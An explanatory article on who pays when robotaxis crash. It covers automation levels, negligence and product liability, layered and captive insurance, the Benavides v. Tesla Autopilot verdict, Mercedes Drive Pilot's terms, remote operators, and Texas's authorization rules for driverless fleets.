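# Robotaxi liability and insurance: how self-driving operators cover crashes by self-insuring or buying commercial policies

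## What a robotaxi crash costs and the ways to pay for it

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with nobody at the wheel. Several thousand now carry passengers in American cities, and they sometimes crash. After a crash with a human driver, the injured person usually claims against that driver's insurance. A robotaxi has no driver to claim against, so the money has to come from the companies behind the car, their insurers, or both.

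In an ordinary crash, a robotaxi with one rider aboard might turn across a junction and hit the side of another car. The rider has a concussion, the other driver has a broken wrist and misses six weeks of work, and both cars need repairs.

Injuries are usually the largest cost and the hardest to predict, because they include lost wages and compensation for pain as well as medical bills, and a jury may value the pain at many times the bills. Damage to the cars comes next. A robotaxi's sensors and software can make it worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Dan Bratshpis, co-founder of the insurer INSHUR, in Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Happens to Auto Insurance When There Are No Drivers?* The company also pays for its legal defence, even when it wins. That includes lawyers and engineers who can reconstruct from the car's logs what the software detected and did.

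Insurers separate these costs by who suffers them. The rider and the other driver make third-party claims, which are demands for payment by someone other than the insured. Liability insurance does not cover repairs to the robotaxi itself, because that loss is the owner's.

The injured people could send their demands to several companies:

- the developer of the driving software and sensors
- the owner of the vehicle, which may be a separate leasing or finance company
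- the fleet manager, which charges, cleans and repairs the cars
- the ride app through which the passenger booked
- the carmaker that built the underlying vehicle

One company may fill several of these roles, and the arrangement can change from city to city. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, works with Uber in Austin and competes with it in San Francisco, and in both cities it relies on outside firms such as Hertz and Avis for maintenance. Bratshpis gives an example of the trouble this can cause, in which a technician damages a radar unit during a service and the car later crashes. He argues that current policies do not make clear whether that is an auto insurance claim or a product liability claim. He sells insurance in this market and would benefit from demand for new products, but the gap he describes is easy to see. The other driver may also be partly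 to blame, which would reduce what any of these companies owes.

### Levels of automation

How much responsibility moves from a person to a company depends partly on how much of the driving the car was doing. The usual scale has six levels and comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes the same levels by who drives and who has to pay attention.

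| Level | SAE name | Who drives | What the human must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The human; the system gives warnings or momentary help | Drive and monitor |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The human, with continuous help on either steering or speed | Drive and monitor |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The human, with continuous help on both | Drive and monitor |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system | Be available to take over on request |
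| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, within limited service areas | Ride |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, on all roads and in all conditions | Ride |

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, at Level 3 or above. Driverless taxis work at Level 4. SAE International points out that the level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, since one car can have several features at different levels. After a crash, investigators therefore need to know what the car could do and which features were switched on.

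### Negligence and product liability

Most car-crash claims in the United States rest on negligence. According to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the injured person has to prove that the defendant had a duty of care, breached it, and so caused damage. With a human driver, the breach is often simple to name, such as running a red light or looking at a phone, but a robotaxi has no driver to make these mistakes. The company can still be negligent, for example by skipping a sensor inspection or keeping cars on the road in weather the system could not handle, but the claimant has to find that carelessness in the company's operations. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, calls this the "empty driver's seat" puzzle and illustrates it with an October 2023 crash in San Francisco, when a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian.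 The software misread the impact as a collision from the side, when the person was directly in the car's path. The paper treats Cruise as the proper defendant because it designed the software, which is an argument about a product rather than a driver's carelessness.

Product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for harm caused by a defect in its product. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a product is defective if it has a manufacturing flaw, a defective design or inadequate instructions, according to the online law text Open Casebook. Greenberg Traurig's examples for self-driving cars are a faulty sensor, an algorithm that fails to predict what a pedestrian will do, and a failure to disclose the system's operating limits. A claimant alleging a manufacturing defect does not have to prove carelessness. Design claims are harder because, under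 the Restatement, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which for driving software takes expert evidence about code.

A crash alone does not prove a defect because, as Open Casebook notes, people also get hurt by products that work as they should. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability already supply the basic legal tools for self-driving cars, but it identifies cases that fit them badly. In one example, a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist and hits another vehicle, and nobody can point to one design flaw or programming mistake. Even so, claims seem likely to shift eventually from negligence toward product liability, as the tort scholar Robert Rabin expects in Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*.

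The distinction affects who pays, because businesses usually buy separate insurance for each. A commercial auto policy covers liability from using a vehicle, and a product liability policy covers liability from defects in the company's products. A company that both develops the ADS and runs the taxis can face both kinds of claim in one lawsuit, and its two insurers may each think the other should cover the loss.

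### How insurance divides a loss

An insurance policy replaces an uncertain loss with a known payment, the premium. In return, the insurer agrees to pay claims of a stated kind up to a limit, which is the most it will pay for one incident or one year. Large companies usually build cover in layers rather than give a whole risk to one insurer.

The bottom layer is often a self-insured retention, the first part of each loss, which the company pays before any insurer does. It resembles the deductible on a household policy, but with a deductible the insurer typically pays the injured person and then bills its customer, while with a retention the company usually handles and pays the claim itself until it has used up the retention. The primary policy comes next, followed by one or more excess policies, whose insurers pay only once the layer below has run out.

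Suppose the rider in the junction crash turns out to have a lasting brain injury, and the total comes to $3 million. The operator, the company that runs the robotaxi service, has a retention of $500,000, a primary policy with a $1 million limit above that, and an excess policy with a $5 million limit above the primary. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is standard. The table shows this loss alongside a small one and a very large one.

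| Total loss | Operator's retention | Primary insurer | Excess insurer | Left over for the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $3 million | $500,000 | $1 million | $1.5 million | $0 |
| $8 million | $500,000 | $1 million | $5 million | $1.5 million |

In the $8 million case, the operator pays the bottom and top portions of the claim, for a total of $2 million. In the $40,000 case, it pays the whole claim itself despite having three layers of protection.

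Contract terms can change these amounts a good deal. Some policies count legal defence against the limit, so each dollar spent on lawyers leaves a dollar less for the injured person, while others pay for defence on top of the limit. If $5 million is also the most the excess insurer will pay in a year, three crashes of $3 million each use up $4.5 million of it. A fourth would need another $1.5 million from that layer, but only $500,000 would be left, so the operator would owe the remaining $1 million on top of its retention.

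### From self-insurance to a full policy

The operator in the example both self-insures and buys a policy. Most practical arrangements also combine the two, though people often speak as if a company does only one or the other.

A robotaxi company's options range from paying every claim from its own funds to buying insurance that covers losses from the first dollar, or close to it. Every US state has some rule on financial responsibility, the legal duty to show that one can pay for the harm one's vehicle causes. Many states let a company with enough money meet this duty with a certificate of self-insurance instead of a policy. A taxi business buying this kind of insurance would normally get a fleet policy, a single commercial policy for a group of vehicles. Even with a generous fleet policy, the company still pays for losses above the limit and for anything the policy excludes.

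The size of the retention determines where a company sits between these two points. If the retention in the example rose from $500,000 to $5 million, the operator would pay the entire $3 million loss but could still truthfully say that it has insurance. An outsider therefore learns fairly little from a general statement about cover. *Goldman Sachs predicts autonomous cars will slash insurance costs by 50%* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes Waymo's head of risk and insurance, Tilia Gode, comparing the company's cover to a taxi company's fleet insurance. The comparison describes the form of the cover but not how much of each loss Waymo pays itself.

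A captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, makes it even harder to distinguish self-insurance from commercial insurance. It writes a policy, collects premiums and sets money aside for claims, but the money stays inside the corporate group. The group sheds risk only if the captive buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Sometimes an outside insurer issues the policy and the captive reinsures it, so a claimant sees an unrelated company's name on a policy that the operator's own group largely funds.

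Keeping the loss within one corporate group can also save on lawsuits. An ordinary insurer that pays for a crash gains the right, called subrogation, to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the maker of a defective part. Buchanan and Myers (2023), two insurance lawyers at Covington & Burling, observe that when a carmaker insures its own cars, the insurer and the possible defendant are the same, so a subrogation suit would be pointless. Their argument concerns insurance that carmakers sell to drivers, and they add that reinsurance complicates it. The same reasoning applies to a robotaxi developer with a captive insurer.

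### Why personal car insurance does not fit

Personal car insurance is designed around a human driver. Buchanan and Myers explain that insurers set the premium partly on the policyholder's accident history. Responsibility for a crash also depends on which driver was at fault. A robotaxi has no such history, and a mistake in its software may be present in every car running the same version. Personal policies also commonly exclude carrying passengers for payment, and standard forms exclude some losses to electronic equipment and data in wording that predates lidar, the laser sensors many robotaxis depend on. A commercial policy solves only part of this. Bratshpis finds that commercial prices also reflect driving behaviour and that the policies are also written for a person making decisions on the road.

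The Travelers Institute, an arm of the insurer Travelers, argued in 2021 that auto insurance should remain the first source of payment for crashes involving automated cars. Buchanan and Myers report its reasoning that auto insurers pay fairly quickly, while relying on product liability alone would push people into long lawsuits over minor collisions. If the car was defective, the insurer could pay first and then recover the money from the manufacturer through subrogation. Travelers has a stake in that conclusion, but its point about small claims is strong. The other driver in the junction crash needs the car repaired this month, not after a ruling on the software in three years. The same approach would work for robotaxis if the operator held the policy and the insurer priced it for the fleet.

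Legal scholars have proposed replacing this system. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would collect fees from manufacturers to reimburse auto insurers for claims, and Kyle Logue would have manufacturers compensate the victims of every crash involving their vehicles, whatever the cause. In 2023, Buchanan and Myers judged such schemes a distant prospect. Greenberg Traurig's 2026 advisory still describes liability law that varies by state, with no federal statute.

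### The size of the business

Waymo carries "over half a million trips each week", a spokesperson said on November 17, 2026, in a statement relayed by the forecasting site FutureSearch. Miles matter more than trips to an insurer, because an empty robotaxi can also hit someone. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed state data showing that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of them with no rider aboard. Waymo reported 201 collisions over that distance. The state counts any contact, however minor, so many of these would have led to a small claim or none.

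Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that Waymo plans to expand from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of a $5 billion loan. A Reuters summary, Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026), adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and attributes the plan to people familiar with the matter. The plan could slip. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered work zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every market, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

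## Who is legally responsible at each level of automation

Liability insurance pays only when the insured is liable, so anyone claiming against a robotaxi company first has to show why it owes them money. A lawyer would usually ask four questions, in this order:

1. Was the automation on when the car crashed?
2. What level of automation was it?
3. Who had the driving task at that moment: a person in the car, a person at a remote desk, or the software?
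4. Did a product defect cause the crash, or a careless act such as skipped maintenance, bad remote assistance or sending the car out in conditions it could not handle?

If the automation was off, the case is an ordinary one about a human driver, and the level does not matter. If it was on, the lawyer needs to know who was driving before looking for a mistake, because a careless driver and a badly designed product lead to different defendants. The usual answers look like this:

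| Situation | Who has the driving task | Whom the injured person claims against first | What the two sides argue about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 feature in a private car | The human | The driver, and sometimes the carmaker too | Whether the design made inattention too easy |
| Level 3 feature in a private car | The system, until the human takes over | The driver or the carmaker, depending on timing | When the car asked for help, and whether the driver could respond |
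| Level 4 robotaxi with nobody at the wheel | The system | The operator | A defect, or carelessness in running the fleet |
| Level 4 robotaxi with a safety monitor | The system, with a person expected to step in | The operator | Whether the software or the monitor failed |

Much of the evidence is in the company's records, which can put the injured person at a disadvantage. In the Florida lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot described below, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

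### Level 2 and the Benavides verdict

At Level 2 the human is still the driver, and injured people ordinarily sue for that driver's negligence. They can also sue the carmaker, but MTLR's *Driving Uncertainty*, a law review post, calls product liability claims over partly automated cars unpromising because the claimant generally has to prove a defect. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Benavides v. Tesla was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party.

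On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

Before trial, the court dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, according to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side. Two main issues remained. The first was whether Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could switch it on in unsafe places and it did too little to check that they were paying attention. The second was whether Tesla's marketing had suggested abilities the system lacked, which could justify punitive damages, which are meant to punish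 the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a geofence to stop Autopilot working on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also said the data and video showed that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe and given no warning, as Fortune (2025) reported during the trial. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, and had evidence for this. Its manuals warned owners to be ready to intervene at all times, and he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's controls.

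On August 1, 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The news site CarComplaints reports Tesla's exact share of each award, and dividing those shares by 33% gives the full amounts.

| Part of the award | Full amount | Tesla owes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
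| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Under the Florida rules that applied in 2019, Tesla owed compensation only for its own share of the fault, but it alone owed the punitive damages. As a result, it owed about $243 million with a third of the blame. McGee's share of the compensation is about $86 million, far more than any ordinary driver's insurance would cover.

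A robotaxi has no driver to share the blame, as McGee did. If a driverless car had caused the same injuries and the jury had blamed no one else, the operator could have owed the whole $129 million before any punitive damages. An insurer using Benavides to estimate robotaxi losses should probably start from that figure rather than Tesla's $42.57 million share.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a ruling made public on February 20, 2026. She found that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in August, according to a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation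 that supports Tesla in the case.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the argument for reversal in detail. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary buyer would expect. The risk-utility test, like the Restatement, calls for a reasonable alternative design. Both tests judge the product by what engineers knew when the company made it.

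The Chamber argues that in 2019 the three missing features were not standard and buyers did not expect them. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for things that are not there and be hit from behind. The concern about phantom braking is fair, but the argument from common practice seems weaker, at least under the risk-utility test, because a reasonable alternative design can exist before most carmakers adopt it. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members write nearly 63% of US property and casualty insurance, was among the groups that joined the brief. Insurers evidently see verdicts like this one as a cost to them as well as to Tesla.

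The punitive award may be easier to attack than the finding of liability. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) says the award has no legal basis when the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Electrek reported that Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's $42.57 million share, the cap would be about $128 million and Tesla's total bill about $170 million. The base matters because the $200 million punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share but only about 1.6 times the full $129 million in compensatory damages.

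Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again.

### Level 3 and the Mercedes promise

Because a Level 3 driver has to take over when the car asks, responsibility can change hands in the seconds before a crash.

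In March 2022, *Road & Track* reported that Mercedes-Benz would take full legal responsibility whenever Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for slow highway traffic, was active. Two lawyers, Nelson and Niehaus (2022), called the commitment "practically illusory" in its effect on American consumers, insurers and liability lawyers. A British report, *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars*, described a narrower promise that covered faults in the technology but not a driver's failure to take proper care. After a ten-second warning, the driver would be responsible again, even if they had not yet taken over.

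Mercedes is more cautious still in its American contract. The subscription terms, Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT* (2024), call the person in the driver's seat a "fallback-ready user", who may take their hands off the wheel, look away and do other things, but must take control when the car prompts them or when circumstances make the need obvious. If the user does not respond, the car starts an emergency stop. Mercedes accepts no liability for misuse or for a third party's negligence. The customer gives up claims against Mercedes for any damage that their own insurance does or could cover, and their insurer gives up its right of subrogation. Disputes go to individual arbitration unless the customer opts out within 30 days.

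Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2023 that Mercedes had promised very little. The Changing Lanes newsletter essay *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* summarises his view that the company accepted liability for product defects, which the law imposes anyway, but not the liability that would matter in a wrongful-death suit over the car's driving. Koopman calls this a "moral crumple zone" strategy, using the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for an arrangement in which a human takes the blame for a machine's failure.

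Mercedes's liability limits do not apply to death or personal injury, and they do not bind a pedestrian who never signed the contract, so the newsletter overstates them when it says they cover all claims. The contract probably matters most for damage to the customer's own car, which the customer's insurer would pay for without being able to recover the money from Mercedes. Koopman's criticism holds up better, because Mercedes does not promise in the terms to pay for a crash just because Drive Pilot was driving. An injured person who cannot prove a defect may still have to seek compensation from the human driver.

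Disputes over the timing of a handover could be harder to resolve than disputes over the wording of the contract. At 40 mph, a car covers about 590 feet in ten seconds. If it asks the driver to take over and hits a stopped truck four seconds later, while the driver is still putting down a book, the carmaker could argue that the driver failed to respond, and the driver could argue that no reasonable person would have been ready.

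In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), Koopman and the law professor William Widen ask whether the human becomes responsible as soon as a takeover request appears or only after a grace period. The ten-second grace period comes from a United Nations standard used in Europe, which no US state had adopted when they wrote. They also note that a car might hand over control when a crash is already unavoidable. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) lists the unanswered takeover request among the known gaps in SAE International's scale and suggests that the human and the system should share responsibility at Level 3.

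### Why the operator is the natural defendant at Level 4

A passenger in a Level 4 taxi does not drive, so a claimant can hardly blame the passenger's driving for a crash. The operator decides where and in what weather the cars run, how often to inspect them, and who responds when one gets stuck. If it also wrote the software, it is responsible for the product too. It is usually the easiest company to identify after a crash, and it probably has more money than anyone else involved.

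California law defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. Advocate's *Preventing a collision with the future* notes that, when the seat is empty, the operator could arguably be the manufacturer or the software's designer. Texas has its own statutory definition.

The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco shows how liability can be divided even when a robotaxi has no driver. A human driver in another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, according to a California order quoted in *Operational Agency*. A lawyer would treat these as two events, with the human driver an obvious defendant for the first impact and Cruise the likely defendant for the injuries from the dragging.

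A claimant does not always need to find a flaw in the code, and could instead argue that the company knew about a problem and kept sending cars out. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in five cities after its cars drove into standing water, despite a software recall meant to prevent that, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). In Austin, the school district documented at least 25 cases in one school year of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, but Changing Lanes reports further violations in January and March. In cases like these, emails and recall notices would support the claimant's argument, and a jury may find them easier to follow than expert testimony about software.

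Lawyers who defend manufacturers argue that companies will not be liable for every driverless crash. Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) notes that in many states a manufacturer can avoid liability if it took reasonable care and its product met the state of the art. A robotaxi could therefore injure someone without anyone being legally at fault, though a claimant who can show careless operation can still seek damages on that basis.

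*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes Koopman's proposal to place computer drivers under a federal duty of care, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach, which would remove much of this uncertainty. A claimant could then argue that the car ran a red light, as in any other crash, instead of proving a design defect. Germany spreads liability among manufacturer, owner and driver.

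Operators can also accept responsibility voluntarily. Waymo does so in every market, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, including Austin and Atlanta, where Uber handles the fleet's logistics. The newsletter cites no contract or filing for this claim, and it calls for states to make such acceptance a condition of a permit. Even if Waymo accepts responsibility for its driving software, an injured person could still name Uber in a lawsuit and leave the two companies to settle who pays.

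### Safety monitors and remote operators

Many robotaxi services begin with an employee or contractor in the car who can intervene, so that person might be at fault in a crash.

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to a lesser felony and did not go to jail. County prosecutors had declined to charge Uber criminally, citing a lack of evidence, according to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

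In a civil claim, by contrast, the operator is usually liable for a monitor's mistake, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. If a staffing contractor employs the monitor, the claim may also involve that firm and its insurer. How responsibility is divided between the human and the software can still affect whether the auto insurer or the product liability insurer pays. *Law Proofing the Future* recounts that this division was also in dispute in Nilsson v. General Motors, a lawsuit by a motorcyclist who collided with a self-driving test car.

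More recently, Tesla reported 17 robotaxi crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all with the ADS engaged and a monitor aboard. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces the company's account of each crash. In six of them, someone else hit a stationary Tesla, so the natural claim is against the other party.

In two other crashes, a remote operator had taken over after the ADS got stuck or needed directions and the monitor asked for help. One operator drove the car over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. A third remote operator hit a tree stump at 2 mph in Houston in May 2026 while trying to get a car out of a dead-end road. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that this was the first crash for which Tesla listed the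 driver as remote on its crash form.

Determining fault in these cases requires knowing what the remote operator did, as well as whether the automated driving system was engaged. Driving into a fence is ordinary negligence, and proving it takes a recording of what the operator saw and did rather than an expert on machine learning. Three crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate for remote operation, because Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators take over.

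In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, quoted by Electrek, Waymo said that it does not use remote driving and that its remote staff give guidance, which the software can accept or reject. The one exception is a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 mph, which Waymo said it had never used outside training. If Waymo's staff gave bad advice and the car followed it, a claimant could blame the adviser, the software or both. Any of these claims would lead back to Waymo, so the injured person would have less reason to care which was at fault.

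### Tesla's Level 2 and Level 4 labels

An SAE level describes how the manufacturer intended a feature to work, and a court can decide responsibility for itself, as Widen and Koopman point out in JURIST. Uber called its Arizona car Level 4 but gave the safety driver the same job as someone supervising a Level 2 Tesla. Widen and Koopman were writing about criminal law, but the same reasoning should apply to a civil claim. The level does not make anyone liable, though it helps a lawyer decide whom to investigate and a jury may give it weight.

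Companies still have good reason to care which label they use. Tesla has told regulators that most of its cars have Level 2 driver assistance. Its manual for FSD (Supervised), the version sold to private owners, makes the driver responsible for the car's speed and control at all times, according to Changing Lanes. Texas rules that took effect on May 28, 2026 required companies running commercial driverless vehicles to certify that the vehicles operate at Level 4. Tesla certified 42 cars, and Waymo certified 577. Tesla has not disclosed how it concluded that its cars qualify, according to The Next Web.

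Suppose two Tesla Model Ys each hit a cyclist while turning right. One is supervised by its private owner, and the other is a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat. The cyclist hit by the private car would first claim against the owner and the owner's insurer, and Tesla could answer any claim against it by blaming the owner for not watching, as it did with McGee. The cyclist hit by the robotaxi would claim directly against Tesla. Tesla could not easily argue that someone else should have been driving, because it had certified the car as able to drive itself.

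The two labels could both be accurate, because a level belongs to a feature. The same Model Y could run a supervised system for its owner and a different one in a taxi fleet. The public record does not show how much the two versions differ in practice. If the software is nearly the same, people injured by privately owned Teslas could cite the Texas certification as evidence that the company considered it capable of driving alone. Tesla could reply that the certification covers a small fleet on selected roads, with remote staff available to help. A lawyer for an injured cyclist would want to see the tests behind the Level 4 claim.

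## Meeting the insurance requirement in Texas

In an application to the state, Tesla declared that its 42 Texas robotaxis could drive themselves and, as the application required, that they had liability cover. Texas introduced this application process with Senate Bill 2807, which passed in May 2025 by 30 votes to 1 in the Senate and 96 to 42 in the House. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* shows both the deleted and the new wording.

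### Who needs an authorization

A company needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially on public roads in a Level 4 or 5 vehicle without a human driver, whether the vehicle is a robotaxi or a truck. A private owner using a self-driving car for personal trips does not need authorization, but the car must still meet the state's equipment and insurance conditions for all automated vehicles.

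Under the bill, a "human driver" is a person in the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving. The City of Austin asked TxDMV whether this included someone steering from a remote desk. TxDMV replied in *Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), the notice adopting the state's rules, that a remote operator does not count because they are not in the vehicle. A company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by having staff steer from an office. It is less clear whether a safety monitor in the car counts. The bill includes monitoring the road in the driving task, so a company could argue that its monitor is a human driver and that it needs no authorization while the monitor is aboard.

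The bill took effect on September 1, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 90 days after the state's rules came into force. TxDMV opened applications in April 2026, according to its *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), and enforcement began on May 28. Since then, a company that runs driverless cars commercially without an authorization commits a Class B misdemeanor, and each day of operation is a separate offense.

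### What the applicant signs

The application is online and free. The company gives its name, business type, contact details and state file number, and then the identification number, year, make and model of each vehicle. It also submits a written statement, which can come from the company itself or from the manufacturer of the vehicle or the ADS, that each vehicle is:

1. capable of obeying Texas traffic and motor vehicle laws
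2. equipped with a recording device that the manufacturer installed
3. equipped with an ADS that complies with federal law, including federal safety standards
4. capable of coming to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a collision if the ADS fails
5. registered and titled under Texas law
6. covered by liability insurance or self-insurance, in at least the amount that state or federal law requires for the vehicle's type and use

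None of the six mentions an SAE level. The Level 4 claim comes from the definition of an automated motor vehicle, which must be capable of Level 4 or 5. Austin wanted applicants to disclose the level explicitly, but TxDMV replied that it had no power to require this.

The applicant must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan explains how to reach a support specialist while the car is operating, how to move and tow the car safely, and how to tell whether the ADS is engaged. Knowing whether the ADS was engaged could later help settle who was driving when the car crashed. The department's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans, including those from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Avride, and from truck developers such as Aurora.

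Texas accepts a company's statement that it meets the insurance requirement, and the rules do not require the insurer's name, a policy number, a limit or a copy of a self-insurance certificate. TxDMV must approve any complete application. The City of Dallas wanted applicants to supply their crash history, but TxDMV answered that the statute did not allow it to ask for this. TxDMV would probably give the same answer to a proposal that applicants supply a copy of their policy.

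TxDMV can demand an updated signed statement at any time, and the company then has five days to provide it. But the company could respond by just signing another one. The signature still has some value, because TxDMV requires it to make the statement enforceable, and a company that signed falsely would have to explain that after a crash.

Texas is more likely to check for insurance on the road. Police can ask a vehicle's operator for proof of coverage, and they must try to confirm it through a state verification program before writing a ticket. After a collision, a ride-hailing driver must show proof to the police, insurers and other people directly involved. Since Texas now treats a robotaxi as a ride-hailing driver for insurance purposes, the company presumably has to keep the proof in the car or have its support staff send it.

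### Suspension and appeal

TxDMV can take away an authorization for missing paperwork or for unsafe driving, and the procedures are very different.

A company must update its documents within 30 days of a material change, such as adding a vehicle. If it misses that deadline or ignores a request from TxDMV, the department can immediately suspend, revoke or cancel its authorization. The department promptly restores the authorization once the company files the document.

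Safety cases take longer. TxDMV has to find that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It then proceeds as follows:

1. TxDMV sends a notice with its evidence and gives the company a reasonable period to fix the problem and certify the fix.
2. If the company does not do so, TxDMV issues a decision to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorization for that vehicle.
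3. The company has 10 days to request a review, and TxDMV has 10 days to complete it. The penalty starts only when the decision becomes final.
4. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing before the State Office of Administrative Hearings. If the hearing does not happen in time, the authorization comes back automatically.

A company that uses all the time allowed could keep a car on the road for about 20 days after TxDMV decides to suspend it. The hearing deadline is less clear because the statute allows 60 days from TxDMV's final determination, while the department's public guide, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, counts 60 days from the department's request for a hearing. That request could come up to 20 days after the determination, so a company near the deadline would rely on the statute.

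Neither procedure is well suited to a lapse in insurance. An uninsured robotaxi may drive well, so it would be hard to call unsafe. The paperwork procedure fits better, because a lapse would make the company's signed statement untrue and the company would have to report the change within 30 days. But TxDMV might not learn of the lapse if the company did not report it. The daily misdemeanor also appears to cover only a missing authorization or emergency plan, and the insurance condition is in a separate subsection. Driving without the ordinary minimum coverage is an offense under a different chapter.

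### The software as operator

The bill also changed who counts as the vehicle's legal operator. Previously, the owner of the ADS was the operator, but "solely" for judging whether the vehicle had obeyed traffic and motor vehicle laws. Now the ADS itself is the operator whenever it is engaged, for purposes "including" that one. Police issue traffic citations to the authorization holder, or to the vehicle's owner if there is no authorization. If a Waymo car runs a red light on a trip booked through Uber, the ticket goes to Waymo if Waymo holds the authorization.

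The word "solely" had kept the old rule out of injury lawsuits. The word "including" leaves room for the new rule to apply in them, and either side could try to use it. A company might argue that the software was driving and none of its employees was careless, so the injured person must prove a product defect. The injured person could reply that an operator has to drive with reasonable care, and that the company that put the software on the road should be liable when the software does not. This argument is close to Koopman's proposal for a duty of care for computer drivers, although Texas lawmakers did not write such a duty into the bill.

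The bill has no section on civil liability, so a court would have to settle the question. Software cannot pay a judgment, and nothing in the bill relieves the company running the cars of responsibility for its own decisions. The change therefore seems more likely to affect how lawyers frame a claim than which company pays.

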